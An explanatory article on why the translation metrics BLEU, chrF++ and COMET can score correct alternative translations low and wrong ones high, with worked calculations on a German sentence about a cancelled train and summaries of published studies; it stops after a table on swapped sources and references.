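# Why BLEU, chrF++ and COMET can miss valid alternative translations

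## One source sentence, many correct translations

BLEU, chrF++ and COMET are automatic metrics that give a machine translation a score, which researchers use as an estimate of its quality. All three compare the translation with a second translation of the same passage, usually one written by a professional translator. BLEU counts the runs of words that the two translations share, while chrF++ counts mostly runs of characters. COMET feeds both translations and the original text into a neural network trained on human quality ratings. Most sentences have several good translations, but the professional translator wrote only one of them.

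The *source* is the text to be translated. The *candidate* (many papers say "hypothesis" or "output") is the translation that a metric scores, and the *reference* is the translation it is compared with. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reference-based metrics, which need a reference, from quality estimation, which scores a candidate from the source alone. WMT (2026), the annual Conference on Machine Translation, labels the references in its test data as human, as machine output that a person has corrected, or as automatic.

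### Why developers want a score at all

Developers built these metrics to approximate human judgements of translations, which are slow to collect. When Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed BLEU, the oldest of the three, in 2002, a human evaluation could take weeks or months, but developers changed their translation systems daily and needed to know which changes helped. The name is short for "bilingual evaluation understudy" because the metric stands in for human judges when quick or frequent checks are needed.

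Human judgement is still slow. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) timed ten bilingual speakers marking errors in translated passages with two tools. Even with the faster tool, a passage took a little over two minutes. At that rate, one annotator would need nearly seventy hours to compare two versions of a system on a thousand passages, and a team may try dozens of versions. Most decisions about a system's architecture, settings and training data therefore rest on automatic scores, as Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) point out in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*.

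Zouhar and Kocmi found that 55 of 82 papers on translation models from the 2025 conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics reported no human evaluation. An earlier count they cite, covering 769 papers, put that share above 90%. For much published work, then, the automatic score is the only evidence that one system translates better than another. WMT still listed BLEU, chrF (which chrF++ extends) and a 2022 version of COMET among its baselines for 2026, alongside current large language models.

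A *segment-level* score covers a single passage. Segments in WMT's data were single sentences up to 2024 and are now several sentences long. A *system-level* score covers a system's output on a whole test set, and papers use it to rank systems.

Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for comparing systems. In a footnote, they concede that its scores will often differ from human judgments of individual sentences. In their example, a system that writes the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" is penalized heavily if every reference reads "economy of East Asia". They expected such penalties to cancel out when comparing systems, because BLEU treats all systems alike and the references come from several translators with different styles. The second reason does not apply when each segment has only one reference. The first is also weaker than it looks, since one system may reword more freely than another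 and so be penalized more often.

### How correct translations differ

The German sentence "Mir wurde gesagt, dass der Zug ausgefallen ist" is, word for word, roughly "to me was said that the train fallen-out is". *Ausfallen* is the ordinary verb for when something scheduled does not take place. Suppose the reference translation is "I was told that the train had been cancelled". Even this careful translation changes the grammar, making the hearer the subject where the German uses the dative ("to me").

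Now take two candidates:

- Candidate A: "They told me the train was cancelled".
- Candidate B: "I was told that the train had been delayed".

Candidate A is a good translation because a passenger would learn the same thing from it as from the German. It drops "that" and uses a simpler past tense. Its "they" refers to nobody in particular, as is common in spoken English, so like the German it doesn't specify who gave the information. Candidate B differs from the reference in only one of nine words, but because of that word a passenger would wait for a train that isn't coming. BLEU and chrF++ both score B far above A.

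Candidate A shows only some of the ways a correct translation can differ from a reference. The table lists the main ones. The first five examples rework the train sentence, and the last two come from *PETra* (Osmelak, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), a collection of passages in which human translators spelled out or adapted something for foreign readers.

| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
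| Word choice | "I was informed that the train had been cancelled" |
| Word order | "The train had been cancelled, I was told" |
| Active for passive | "They told me that the train had been cancelled" |
| Noun for verb | "I was told of the train's cancellation" |
| One sentence split into two | "The train had been cancelled. That is what I was told." |
| Something made explicit | "Golden Gate" becomes "Golden Gate Bridge" |
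| A cultural item adapted | American "high school" becomes German "Gymnasium" |

Some of these are safer than others. Swapping "told" for "informed" only slightly changes the formality. "Gymnasium" is a looser fit for "high school", since a Gymnasium is the academic branch of German secondary schooling and an American high school takes everyone, but it gives a German reader the right idea of the pupils' age and stage. Whether a translator can add explicit detail depends on the surrounding text. In "The railway staff told me that the train had been cancelled", the railway staff are an invention if the German sentence stands alone, because it does not identify the speaker. If the previous sentence describes a conversation at the ticket office, the same wording may be a sensible clarification.

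The differences between correct translations also add up. Freitag and colleagues give an English headline about the bells of St. Martin's falling silent as churches in Harlem struggle. The ordinary German translation follows the English clause by clause. One paraphrase makes the churches' problems the subject, so that the problems silence the bells. Another starts with the struggling churches and ends with bells that no longer ring. All three report the same news but share very few word sequences. Papineni and colleagues show similar variation in three human references for one Chinese sentence, which open with "a guide to action", "the guiding principle" and "the practical guide".

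A *translation strategy* is the way a translator or a system handles an element of the source, for example by keeping its structure, rephrasing it, replacing it, or leaving it out. For "Mir wurde gesagt", the reference keeps the passive, and candidate A rephrases it as an active clause. Translation scholars often call this a *technique*. Molina and Hurtado Albir (2002), in *Translation techniques revisited*, separate the technique from the translator's *method* and *strategy*. As summarized in Universitat de València's *Translation procedures or techniques*, the method is the global plan for a text, a strategy is a procedure for solving a problem during the work, and techniques or procedures apply to sentences and smaller units. Computational work tends to use "strategy" for the choice visible in the finished text.

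No translation strategy is right or wrong in itself. In *Techniques / strategies (of translation)*, Molina Martínez (2022) treats the choice as functional, depending on the context of the expression and the degree of mismatch between the source and target texts. But *Translating the Untranslatable* (2026) found that people's preferences among translations of hard-to-translate items varied with the strategy as well as the fidelity.

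### What counts as a valid alternative

A *valid alternative* is a translation that is correct and acceptable for its purpose but differs from the reference in wording or construction. A correct translation conveys what the source conveys in sound target language, with no additions, omissions or changes that the job does not allow. An acceptable translation meets the requirements of the job, whether a client has written them down or the occasion implies them. The source and the purpose determine whether a translation is correct, and the reference is used only to establish that it differs.

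A valid alternative may be worse than the reference, equal to it or better. Better alternatives are no longer unusual. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examines WMT's 2024 campaigns in which annotators marked errors in both human and machine translations. The best system outscored the human reference in all three language pairs.

W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a working list of terms for the error-marking scheme Multidimensional Quality Metrics, defines an *error* as a violation of a rule of good writing or good translation "according to specifications". A specification is the document that sets out what the translation must satisfy. The list defines a translation as accurate if it reflects the meaning of the source with nothing added, deleted or changed, "allowing for any differences authorized by translation specifications". Candidate B contains an error because no plausible specification authorises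 turning a cancellation into a delay. The list also defines an *issue*, which is a potential error that typically a program has flagged and no human evaluator has yet examined. A mismatch with the reference is at most an issue, but a metric that counts matches lowers the score without checking whether the mismatch is an error.

When two translations are both acceptable, choosing between them is a matter of stylistic preference. An editor may prefer "I was told" to "they told me" but has no grounds for marking the second as wrong. In its *Guidelines* for volunteer subtitlers, TED asks reviewers not to make changes "just for the sake of making changes". A stylistic choice can be an error only when the job specifies a style and the translation ignores it.

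A translation can suit one context and not another. "They said the train's off" would pass in the subtitles of a chatty video but would look odd in a formal letter of complaint to the railway, even though it reports the same facts in both. In the 2026 translation task of WMT (2026), each sample comes with instructions, such as to render a slangy post in a formal style, and a system that does not follow them commits a translation error. Under such rules, the source and the candidate alone are not enough to judge whether the candidate is valid.

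### Miles into kilometres

Units of measurement are harder to judge by the definition. Suppose an English source says that a hotel is 3 miles from the station, and a German candidate gives the distance as just under 5 kilometres. The candidate changes both the number and the unit, but the distance is right (3 miles is about 4.8 kilometres) and German readers will picture it more easily.

Professional instructions conflict on whether translators may convert units of measurement. OLDI's *Translation guidelines*, which govern the human translations in the FLORES+ benchmark, say "Do not convert any units of measurement". The translation company Flitto has the same rule and marks 15.24 cm as a wrong translation of 6 inches. TED, however, lets its subtitlers convert units to help viewers.

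Translators do use this freedom. Osmelak and colleagues labelled 3,754 cases in which a translator had spelled out or adapted something, most of them in TED subtitles. Of these, 1,722 fell into the category for conversions of measures, school systems and public institutions. In the much smaller part of the collection from the European Parliament, only 13 of 172 cases did. Subject matter probably explains some of that gap, since members of the Parliament seldom give distances in miles.

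The definition still holds, but applying it requires knowing the translation job. Otherwise, one can only reason from the likely purpose. The kilometre version is a valid alternative under TED's rules and an error under OLDI's. The conversion helps the reader of a travel article, but it is probably a mistake in a witness statement, where it matters what the witness actually said. How precise the conversion must be also depends on the purpose. *PETra* includes "3 feet" rendered as "about one meter", which is harmless in a talk but could cause mistakes in instructions for fitting a door. If the arithmetic is wrong, the conversion is an error under any rules.

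BLEU and chrF++ compare a candidate only with a reference, so the job's requirements affect the score only through the choices the reference translator happened to make. If the reference keeps the miles, a candidate that converts them to kilometres loses points. This penalty is correct if the job follows OLDI's rules, but the candidate loses the same number of points if it is for TED's viewers, where the conversion should not be penalised.

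OLDI also asks its translators to stay close to the structure of the source and to add no explanations, so a translator who followed those rules would have little reason to write several of the versions in the table above. The rules are a reasonable way to produce consistent test data, but they don't show what users of a translation system would accept.

### Closeness read as quality

Papineni and colleagues based BLEU on the idea that the closer a machine translation is to a professional human one, the better it is. This is a reasonable assumption when comparing systems of very uneven quality on a large test set, because a garbled translation rarely has much in common with any reference. Similarity to a good translation is some evidence of quality, but a candidate may differ from one good translation only because it resembles another.

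In practice, people take a high score to mean a good translation and a low score to mean a bad one. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) classes translations as usable if they score above 30 on BLEU and above 45 on chrF++, borderline if they pass only one threshold, and unusable if they pass neither. But the two scores measure how much of a translation's wording matches a reference, not whether a reader can use it. For the stranded passenger, candidate A is entirely usable, and candidate B is the worrying one despite its higher scores.

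A low score can result from a mistake in the translation or from a legitimate choice that the reference translator did not make, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. How much this matters depends on how much each metric lowers the score for legitimate choices, and on whether it does so equally for all the systems being compared.

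## How BLEU and chrF++ count overlap

BLEU and chrF++ need no training and no knowledge of either language. A program cuts the candidate and the reference into short runs of words or characters, counts the runs that occur in both, and turns the counts into a score between 0 and 100. A reader can therefore calculate by hand how much each metric deducts for a legitimate choice. The train sentence again serves as the example, and its only reference is "I was told that the train had been cancelled". Candidate A, "They told me the train was cancelled", is correct. Candidate B, "I was told that the train had been delayed", is wrong.

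### BLEU step by step

An *n-gram* is n consecutive words or characters. BLEU uses n-grams of one to four words. For each length, it computes a *precision*, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Eight of Candidate B's nine words are in the reference, so its one-word precision is 8/9. Of its eight two-word n-grams, only "been delayed" fails to match, so its two-word precision is 7/8.

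BLEU *clips* n-gram counts, so each n-gram is matched at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, the candidate "the train the train the train" would have a perfect one-word precision, because all six of its words occur in the reference. "The" and "train" occur there only once each, so clipping lowers the precision to 2/6. With several references, the limit for each n-gram is its highest count in any one of them.

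| Length of run | Candidate A (correct) | Candidate B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 5/7 | 8/9 |
| 2 words | 1/6 | 7/8 |
| 3 words | 0/5 | 6/7 |
| 4 words | 0/4 | 5/6 |

Candidate A shares five words with the reference: "told", "the", "train", "was" and "cancelled". The match on "was" is a coincidence, since it belongs to "I was told" in the reference and to "the train was cancelled" in A. The only two-word sequence they share is "the train", and they share no three-word sequences.

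The program combines the four precisions, p₁ to p₄, with a geometric mean and multiplies the result by a *brevity penalty* (BP):

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

The penalty is there because precision alone favours short candidates. A system could output only the phrases most likely to match and leave out everything difficult. If c is the length of the candidate in words and r the length of the reference, then

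$$BP = 1 \ \text{ if } c \ge r, \qquad BP = e^{\,1 - r/c} \ \text{ if } c < r$$

Candidate A has seven words and the reference has nine, so its brevity penalty is e^(1 − 9/7), or about 0.75. A candidate longer than the reference gets no penalty, since its extra words already lower the precisions.

Candidate A has no matching three-word or four-word runs, so those two precisions are zero. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so the bare formula would give A the same score as gibberish. Programs avoid this by *smoothing*, which means replacing the zeros with small numbers. By default, SacreBLEU, a free program that reproduces WMT's official scores, counts half a match for the first run length without a match and a quarter of a match for the next. This makes A's three-word precision 1/10 and its four-word precision 1/16.

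The two scores are now:

- Candidate B: (8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6)^(1/4) = (5/9)^(1/4) = 0.863, or 86.3.
- Candidate A: 0.75 × (5/7 × 1/6 × 1/10 × 1/16)^(1/4) = 0.124, or 12.4.

The wrong translation scores about seven times as high as the right one.

A's score depends partly on the smoothing setting. SacreBLEU's *bleu.py* offers four options, for which it cites *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* by Chen and Cherry (2014). With these options at their default values, A scores 0, 6.6, 12.4 or 21.6. SacreBLEU also counts a full stop as a word, so ending all three sentences with one would lower B's score to 78.3 and raise A's to 13.5. These choices don't change which candidate scores higher, but they make the BLEU score of a single sentence fairly arbitrary.

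### Whole test sets and single sentences

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for several references and a whole test set, but researchers very often use it with one reference and on single sentences, as Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) point out. To compute *corpus BLEU*, the usual form, the program adds up the matches and the n-grams over all the sentences and applies the formula once to the totals, instead of averaging sentence scores.

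If A and B were the whole test set, the pooled precisions would be 13/16, 8/14, 6/12 and 5/10. The candidates have 16 words in total and the references 18, so the brevity penalty is 0.88 and corpus BLEU is 51.5. Smoothing is unnecessary because B has matches at the n-gram lengths where A has none. Differences in length can also cancel out across a test set, when some translations are shorter than their references and others are longer. But A's unmatched n-grams still count in the totals, so a system that often words things as A does will score lower than one that follows the reference.

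Averaging the two sentence scores would give 49.4. This differs from the corpus BLEU score because corpus BLEU gives long sentences more weight. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2025), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, set out the algebra and found that only one of the 345 papers they inspected had averaged BLEU over sentences.

Cavalin and colleagues also report that the two methods diverge widely in practice. Over 492 system outputs from WMT's 2023 data, the mean was 0.29 for corpus BLEU and 0.39 for averaged sentence scores, and the two correlated at only 0.48. That gap is hard to believe. They also computed corpus BLEU on a thousand random resamplings of each test set and averaged the results, which should be very close to the ordinary corpus score. In an example in SacreBLEU's documentation, the two are 22.669 and 22.675. In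 their data the two correlate at only 0.53, which suggests an error in computing the corpus scores, though that would not affect the algebra.

Corpus scoring remains standard. For example, *Puns Lost in Translation* (2026), a benchmark for translating English puns into French, reports corpus-level BLEU and chrF++ with several references. But single-sentence scores are the best way to see where a translation loses points and why.

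### chrF and chrF++

BLEU treats a word as either a match or a miss. If the reference has "cancelled" and the candidate has "cancels", BLEU gives that word no credit, just as it would an unrelated word. The metric chrF, which Maja Popović introduced in 2015, compares runs of characters, so similar words get partial credit.

With runs of three characters, "cancels" breaks into *can, anc, nce, cel* and *els*. "Cancelled" breaks into *can, anc, nce, cel, ell, lle* and *led*. Four runs are common to both. The precision is therefore 4/5, since four of the candidate's five runs occur in the reference. chrF also uses *recall*, the share of the reference's runs that occur in the candidate, which is 4/7 here. The program repeats this for runs of one to six characters, ignoring the spaces between words, and averages the six precisions and the six recalls. It then combines the two averages, P and R,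 into an F-score:

$$\text{chrF}_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P \cdot R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

The parameter β sets how much more recall counts than precision, and is usually 2. For "cancels" against "cancelled", precision is 0.73, recall is 0.50 and the score is 53.6.

chrF++ adds word n-grams of lengths one and two to the averages. It thus averages eight precisions and eight recalls, and whole words account for a quarter of each. Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, explains both the mixture and the value of β. A score built from word runs of up to four words was often too low for translations that people rated highly. The long runs did most of the damage, because dropping the runs of three and four words improved the agreement with human ratings. Character runs had a milder fault in the other direction, with some segments scoring high that people had rated low. Adding short word runs pulled both kinds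 of outlier towards the middle, though the gain over plain chrF was small and the data covered only translation into English and Russian. As for β, the values 2 and 3 did about equally well, and Popović chose the lower one because too much weight on recall can encourage overlong translations when developers tune a system on the metric.

For the train sentence, SacreBLEU's version of chrF++ gives candidate B a score of 80.0, from an average precision of 0.83 and an average recall of 0.79. Candidate A scores 43.4, from an average precision of 0.51 and an average recall of 0.42. The gap is about half as wide as BLEU's, but B, the wrong translation, is still far ahead. The usability thresholds in *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* would classify A as unusable and B as usable.

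BLEU and chrF++ scores are not directly comparable. In SacreBLEU's documentation, one system's English–German output scores 20.8 on BLEU and 49.0 on chrF++. A chrF++ score of 43 is therefore less impressive than it may look next to a BLEU score of 43.

### What each kind of rewording costs

Candidate A combines several changes. The table shows most of them separately, along with the other rewordings of the train sentence from the previous section. The scores use SacreBLEU's default settings, and the sentences again have no final full stop. Every candidate except B is correct.

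| Candidate | BLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|
| I was told that the train had been canceled | 86.3 | 92.5 |
| **I was told that the train had been delayed (B)** | **86.3** | **80.0** |
| I was informed that the train had been cancelled | 66.1 | 82.3 |
| I was told the train had been cancelled | 61.0 | 86.2 |
| They told me that the train had been cancelled | 61.0 | 77.4 |
| The train had been cancelled, I was told | 43.2 | 76.6 |
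| The train had been cancelled. That is what I was told | 30.7 | 74.4 |
| I was told of the train's cancellation | 19.7 | 45.6 |
| They told me the train was cancelled (A) | 12.4 | 43.4 |

The first two rows have the same BLEU score because each differs from the reference only in the ninth word. One has the American spelling of "cancelled" and the other has the wrong event. Their chrF++ scores differ by more than twelve points. chrF++ counts matching runs of characters, so it gives partial credit to a word that differs only in spelling or ending. This makes it more forgiving than BLEU for languages such as Russian, where a noun takes many forms.

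Replacing "told" with its synonym "informed" lowers BLEU by 34 points, while replacing "cancelled" with "delayed", which changes the meaning, lowers it by only 14. The difference comes from the position of the word. "Delayed" is the last word, so it breaks only one run of each length, the fewest a wrong word can break. "Informed" is the third word and breaks one single word, two pairs, three runs of three and three runs of four.

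Matching character runs doesn't solve this. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) notes that chrF cannot detect the similarity in meaning between "cold" and "freezing". In the train sentence, "informed" and "told" have only two letters in common, whereas five of the seven letters in "delayed" also occur in "cancelled". chrF++ does score the correct "informed" slightly above the wrong "delayed", but only by luck. "Told" is shorter than "cancelled", so replacing it removes fewer of the reference's character runs.

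Leaving out the optional "that" should be the most harmless change in the table, but it lowers BLEU by 39 points. All eight remaining words match, but word sequences that span the gap do not, and the brevity penalty lowers the score by another 12%. chrF++ drops by only 14 points.

The penalty for reordering depends on how many new joins it creates. Neither metric checks where in the sentence a matching run occurs, so moving a clause from the end to the beginning breaks matches only where it joins the surrounding text. "The train had been cancelled, I was told" has one new join, at the comma, and its chrF++ score drops fairly little. Its BLEU score drops more, in good part because SacreBLEU distinguishes capitals by default, so "The" at the start of the sentence doesn't match "the" in the middle. Ignoring capitals would raise the BLEU score from 43.2 to 59.7.

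Splitting the sentence in two has much the same effect, and the added words ("That is what") also lower the precision. Turning a passive into an active, as in "They told me that the train had been cancelled", changes only the first few words and leaves the long stretch after them intact.

That untouched stretch explains why A scores so much lower than the versions with a single change. A replaces "I was" with "They", adds "me", drops "that" and simplifies "had been" to "was". These small changes together leave no three neighbouring words in common with the reference. When changes come every two or three words, the longer matching runs disappear, and BLEU's geometric mean magnifies the loss, so the deductions for several small changes don't simply add up. A translation that is rephrased throughout will lose far more than one with a single large change.

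Turning the verb into a noun lowers the scores for a similar reason. "Cancellation" starts with the same seven letters as "cancelled", so it gets some credit in chrF++ and none in BLEU. The phrase "of the train's cancellation" also drops "that", "had" and "been", and the attached "'s" keeps "train's" from matching "train" as a word.

Making something explicit or adapting it to the reader's culture usually changes the length or replaces a term outright. Length affects the two metrics differently. If the candidate and reference in the fourth row of the table were swapped, so that the candidate had the extra "that", BLEU would hardly change (59.7 instead of 61.0), but chrF++ would rise from 86.2 to 93.0. An extra word lowers precision, while a missing one lowers recall, which chrF++ weights more heavily. chrF++ therefore gives only a small penalty to a candidate with "Golden Gate Bridge" when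 the reference has "Golden Gate", and a larger one in the reverse case. This difference doesn't help cultural substitutions, which replace the term. A German translation with "Gymnasium" where the reference has "Highschool" shares only two letters with it, *s* and *i*. When miles are converted to kilometres, neither the number nor the unit matches.

Scores also depend on how the program splits text into words, which is not obvious in languages written without spaces. SacreBLEU's documentation shows a Japanese output that scores 2.1 with the default splitting and 14.5 with a tool made for Japanese. chrF mostly avoids the problem. For Chinese, Popović submitted only the version that doesn't count runs of words to WMT's 2017 metrics task, because it is unclear what counts as a word in Chinese.

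The train example is only one sentence, but an experiment on whole test sets supports the same conclusion. In *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation*, Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues (2025) used a language model to paraphrase the German text that four systems had produced from signed weather forecasts. They scored each output and its paraphrase against the original human reference. Their version of chrF included word pairs, which makes it chrF++.

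| System | BLEU before | BLEU after | chrF++ before | chrF++ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoStream-SLT | 28.2 | 12.7 | 50.5 | 43.3 |
| SEM-SLT | 23.7 | 10.0 | 45.8 | 38.3 |
| SpaMo | 22.2 | 9.3 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| Signformer | 14.8 | 5.7 | 35.0 | 31.7 |

After paraphrasing, BLEU fell by more than half for every system, and chrF++ fell by 9 to 16 percent. The strongest system's BLEU score after paraphrasing was lower than the weakest system's score before it. Rewording alone can hardly have made the translations half as good, although the language model may have lost some details, and weather forecasts are narrow, formulaic texts whose references are unusually easy to match.

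### Many different outputs, one score

BLEU can score good variants low, but it can also fail to penalize bad ones. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) points out that BLEU has to allow for some variation, and that the way it does so gives an enormous number of bad variants the same score.

Their main example is a garbled machine translation that begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". It has 18 words and punctuation marks, and 10 of its two-word runs appear in at least one of the four references. If the sentence is cut wherever two neighbours don't form a matching pair, the pieces can be shuffled without losing a match. A sentence of length k with b matching pairs has k − b pieces, which can be arranged in (k − b)! orders, where the exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers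 from 1 to k − b. Here that makes 8!, or 40,320. One of those orders starts "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm" and scores no lower than the original. For some sentences from a leading system of the time, the number of orders exceeded 10⁷³.

The same formula applies to the train example. Candidate A has seven words and one matching pair, so there are 6!, or 720, orders that score at least as high. If each word keeps its original capitalization, "Cancelled me was the train they told" would get the same 12.4 as A. Candidate B has nine words and seven matching pairs, so it splits into two pieces that can be swapped. With capitalization again unchanged, "Delayed I was told that the train had been" gets the same 86.3 as B.

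They also show that replacing a word that matches nothing in the references with another such word doesn't change the score. In their example, "when" and "taken" could be replaced with "black" and "helicopters". In candidate B, "delayed" could become "stolen", "repainted" or the correct "canceled". BLEU also weights all words equally, so losing a word essential to the meaning lowers the score no more than losing an article in the same position.

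As Callison-Burch and colleagues acknowledge, the number of possible orders shrinks as translations get closer to a reference. Today's systems rarely scramble their words, so the argument about word order matters less than it did in 2006. Substitution is still a problem. A typical mistake for a modern system is one wrong word in a fluent sentence, and the metric can't distinguish that word from a valid one that the reference doesn't use.

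*DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) tested how often metrics score a translation lower after an error is added. The test used about a thousand reasonable machine translations into English, adding one error at a time to each in 35 different ways. A tie counted as a failure. BLEU scored the damaged version lower 78.7% of the time, and the stronger of two chrF versions did so 88.8% of the time. For critical errors, such as a wrong number or a negation that reverses the meaning, the figures were 80.3% and 91.3%.

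Adding an error to a translation could leave its BLEU score unchanged one time in five, or even raise it. This is probably largely because some errors replaced words that already didn't match the reference, so they removed no matches.

The same tolerance appears when only one translation is valid. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) has language models translate between artificial languages whose rules appear in the prompt, and counts an output as correct only if it is identical to the expected string. BLEU and chrF++ scores were consistently higher than the share of exact matches, and the gap often grew as the task became harder.

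Callison-Burch and colleagues show the combined effect of the two faults with two real system outputs about Kharazi, an Iranian minister who boycotted a conference. One output is muddled and omits that he stayed away. The other conveys everything in the reference, but has "will not attend" where the reference has "would boycott" and "interfering" where it has "meddling". Both outputs have about the same number of matching n-grams. Human judges rated how much of the meaning each output conveyed on a scale of 1 to 5, giving the muddled one 3 and 2 and the good one 5 and 4.

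The good sentence came from an entry in a 2005 evaluation of Arabic–English translation. English speakers had produced it without seeing the Arabic, by choosing among machine-generated alternatives and editing the result. Human judges ranked that entry first, and BLEU ranked it sixth. Callison-Burch and colleagues found a second such case in Systran, a translation system built on hand-written rules, whose quality BLEU badly underestimated relative to systems trained on data. They still considered BLEU suitable for tracking changes to one system and for comparing systems that work in similar ways, but not for comparing systems that work very differently.

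## How COMET and other learned metrics use the reference

COMET uses a large neural network to convert the source, the candidate and the reference into lists of numbers. Instead of counting matching words, a small network then uses these numbers to estimate the rating a person would give the candidate. Researchers call COMET a *learned metric* because its developers fit it to examples that people have rated. Learned metrics give good scores to many rewordings that BLEU scores poorly. Most of them still take the reference as an input, but its effect on their scores is harder to determine than its effect on BLEU scores.

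### From three texts to one number

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, built the metric on XLM-RoBERTa, a language model from Meta that covers about a hundred languages. Meta trained it by hiding words in ordinary text and having it restore them from the context. COMET then works in four steps:

1. The language model processes the source, the candidate and the reference separately. For every word or part of a word it outputs a *vector*, a list of several hundred numbers. The vector also depends on the surrounding words, so "cancelled" gets a different one after "train" than after "cheque".
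2. The model has many layers, and each outputs its own vector for the word. COMET takes a weighted average over the layers and then an average over all the words. This leaves one vector per text: *s* for the source, *h* for the candidate and *r* for the reference.
3. COMET multiplies and subtracts these vectors and joins the results into one long vector, *x*.
4. A small network turns *x* into a single number, the score.

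The third step is where the candidate meets the other two texts:

$$x = [\,h;\ r;\ h \odot s;\ h \odot r;\ |h-s|;\ |h-r|\,]$$

The semicolons join the pieces end to end, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors position by position. If *h* begins with 0.8 and −0.1 and *r* begins with 0.7 and 0.3, their product begins with 0.56 and −0.03, and their absolute difference begins with 0.1 and 0.4. The two texts are close in the first position and further apart in the second. No single position has a meaning a person could name, so we can rarely say why COMET gave a particular score.

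Training adjusts the metric's weights to reduce the squared difference between its output and a human score for the same translation. The language model's weights stay fixed for the first pass through the data and are then adjusted too.

The source vector *s* enters *x* only through its product with *h* and its difference from *h*. Rei and colleagues tried adding *s* itself, but agreement with human judgements improved in only 8 of 18 language pairs, by an average of 0.0009 on Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree that runs from −1 to 1. They left it out because multilingual language models align the vectors of different languages poorly, and because they thought the reference carried the most important information. COMET's reliance on the reference is therefore partly a design decision.

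### The COMET model that most people run

COMET is a family of models whose scores are not comparable with one another. The usual choice is wmt22-comet-da, the default set by Unbabel (2023), the translation company behind COMET. Others build on COMET too, and *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) describes a version fine-tuned for Indian languages.

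The "da" in wmt22-comet-da stands for *direct assessment*, in which a person rates a translation from 0 to 100. The model was trained on the direct assessments that WMT collected from 2017 to 2020. In *COMET-22*, Rei, de Souza and colleagues (2022) combined a direct-assessment model with one trained on marked errors, and entered the combination in WMT's metrics task. On news translations from 2021, the direct-assessment model alone had an average tau of 0.289 with expert judgements of single segments, and the combination had 0.330, compared with 0.104 for BLEU and 0.143 for chrF. A "COMET-22" score in a paper could come from either version.

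The scores of wmt22-comet-da run from 0 to 1, but they are not percentages. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored a file of blank lines as an English–German translation, and it averaged 0.335. Fluent German sentences unrelated to the source averaged 0.373, and a real system's output averaged 0.837. Nearly all useful differences therefore fall in the upper part of the scale, where 0.02 can separate a good system from a middling one. When they ran the same model in an outdated version of the software, the real system's output scored 0.796 instead of 0.837. Of 417 papers they examined, 50 did not state which COMET model they had used.

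### Three relatives

BERTScore is closer to BLEU because it also matches words in the candidate against words in the reference. It pairs each candidate word with the reference word whose vector is most similar, does the same for each reference word, and averages the similarities in each direction. "Informed" therefore gets partial credit when the reference has "told". BERTScore doesn't use the source and wasn't trained on human ratings, so it measures only how similar the candidate is in meaning to the reference and doesn't assess quality separately.

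xCOMET, a later member of the COMET family, marks the stretches of a candidate that it classes as errors, with a severity for each, and also predicts an overall score. Its training data include passages in which people marked errors. MetricX, from Google, adapts a text-generating language model to output a single error score, so lower is better. One version takes the reference, another takes the source, and a hybrid version accepts both.

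### Why rewording costs less, and what still pulls

Replacing "told" with "informed" in the train sentence lowers the BLEU score considerably because the new word breaks nine matching runs. COMET doesn't count matching runs. Its language model gives "told" and "informed" similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts, and the averaging in step two dilutes the remaining difference. Averaging also makes COMET less sensitive to word order, since moving a clause to the front leaves most of the word vectors nearly unchanged. Training on ratings should also help, because people gave similar ratings to wordings they thought equally good, and the small network learned which differences between *h* and *r* had no effect on the rating.

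The most direct pull towards the reference is in *x* itself. Three of its six parts contain *r* and only two contain *s*.

The ratings COMET is trained on may also favor translations worded like the reference. For years, WMT's raters for translation into English could not read the source and compared the candidate with the reference instead. If they marked down wordings that differed from the reference, COMET learned to do the same. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026, discussed below) cite a 2016 study that found the reference influenced ratings, but also a 2017 re-examination that found no significant evidence of this.

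COMET's scores also depend on the kinds of text in its training data. Zouhar and colleagues trained COMET on translations labelled with the year of the WMT campaign, then scored the same test set several times with different years attached. The average score was 0.737 with 2019 and 0.749 with 2021, because the 2021 training data had higher ratings. In a second experiment, they removed the lowest quarter of the English–German ratings from the training data, and the average score of the same German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. A learned metric thus learns which kinds of text usually get high ratings. COMET's training candidates were machine translations, most of which follow the source fairly closely. They probably included few freely reworked sentences, so COMET's scores for such sentences may be unreliable. This is an inference, since neither experiment involved free translations.

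### Swapping the source and swapping the reference

In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) measured how much weight the metrics give to each input. They scored 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions three times each, first with the correct source and reference, then with the source replaced by one from another example, and finally with the reference replaced in the same way.

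| Metric | All inputs match | Wrong source | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL (lower is better) | 3.23 | 12.47 | 15.59 |

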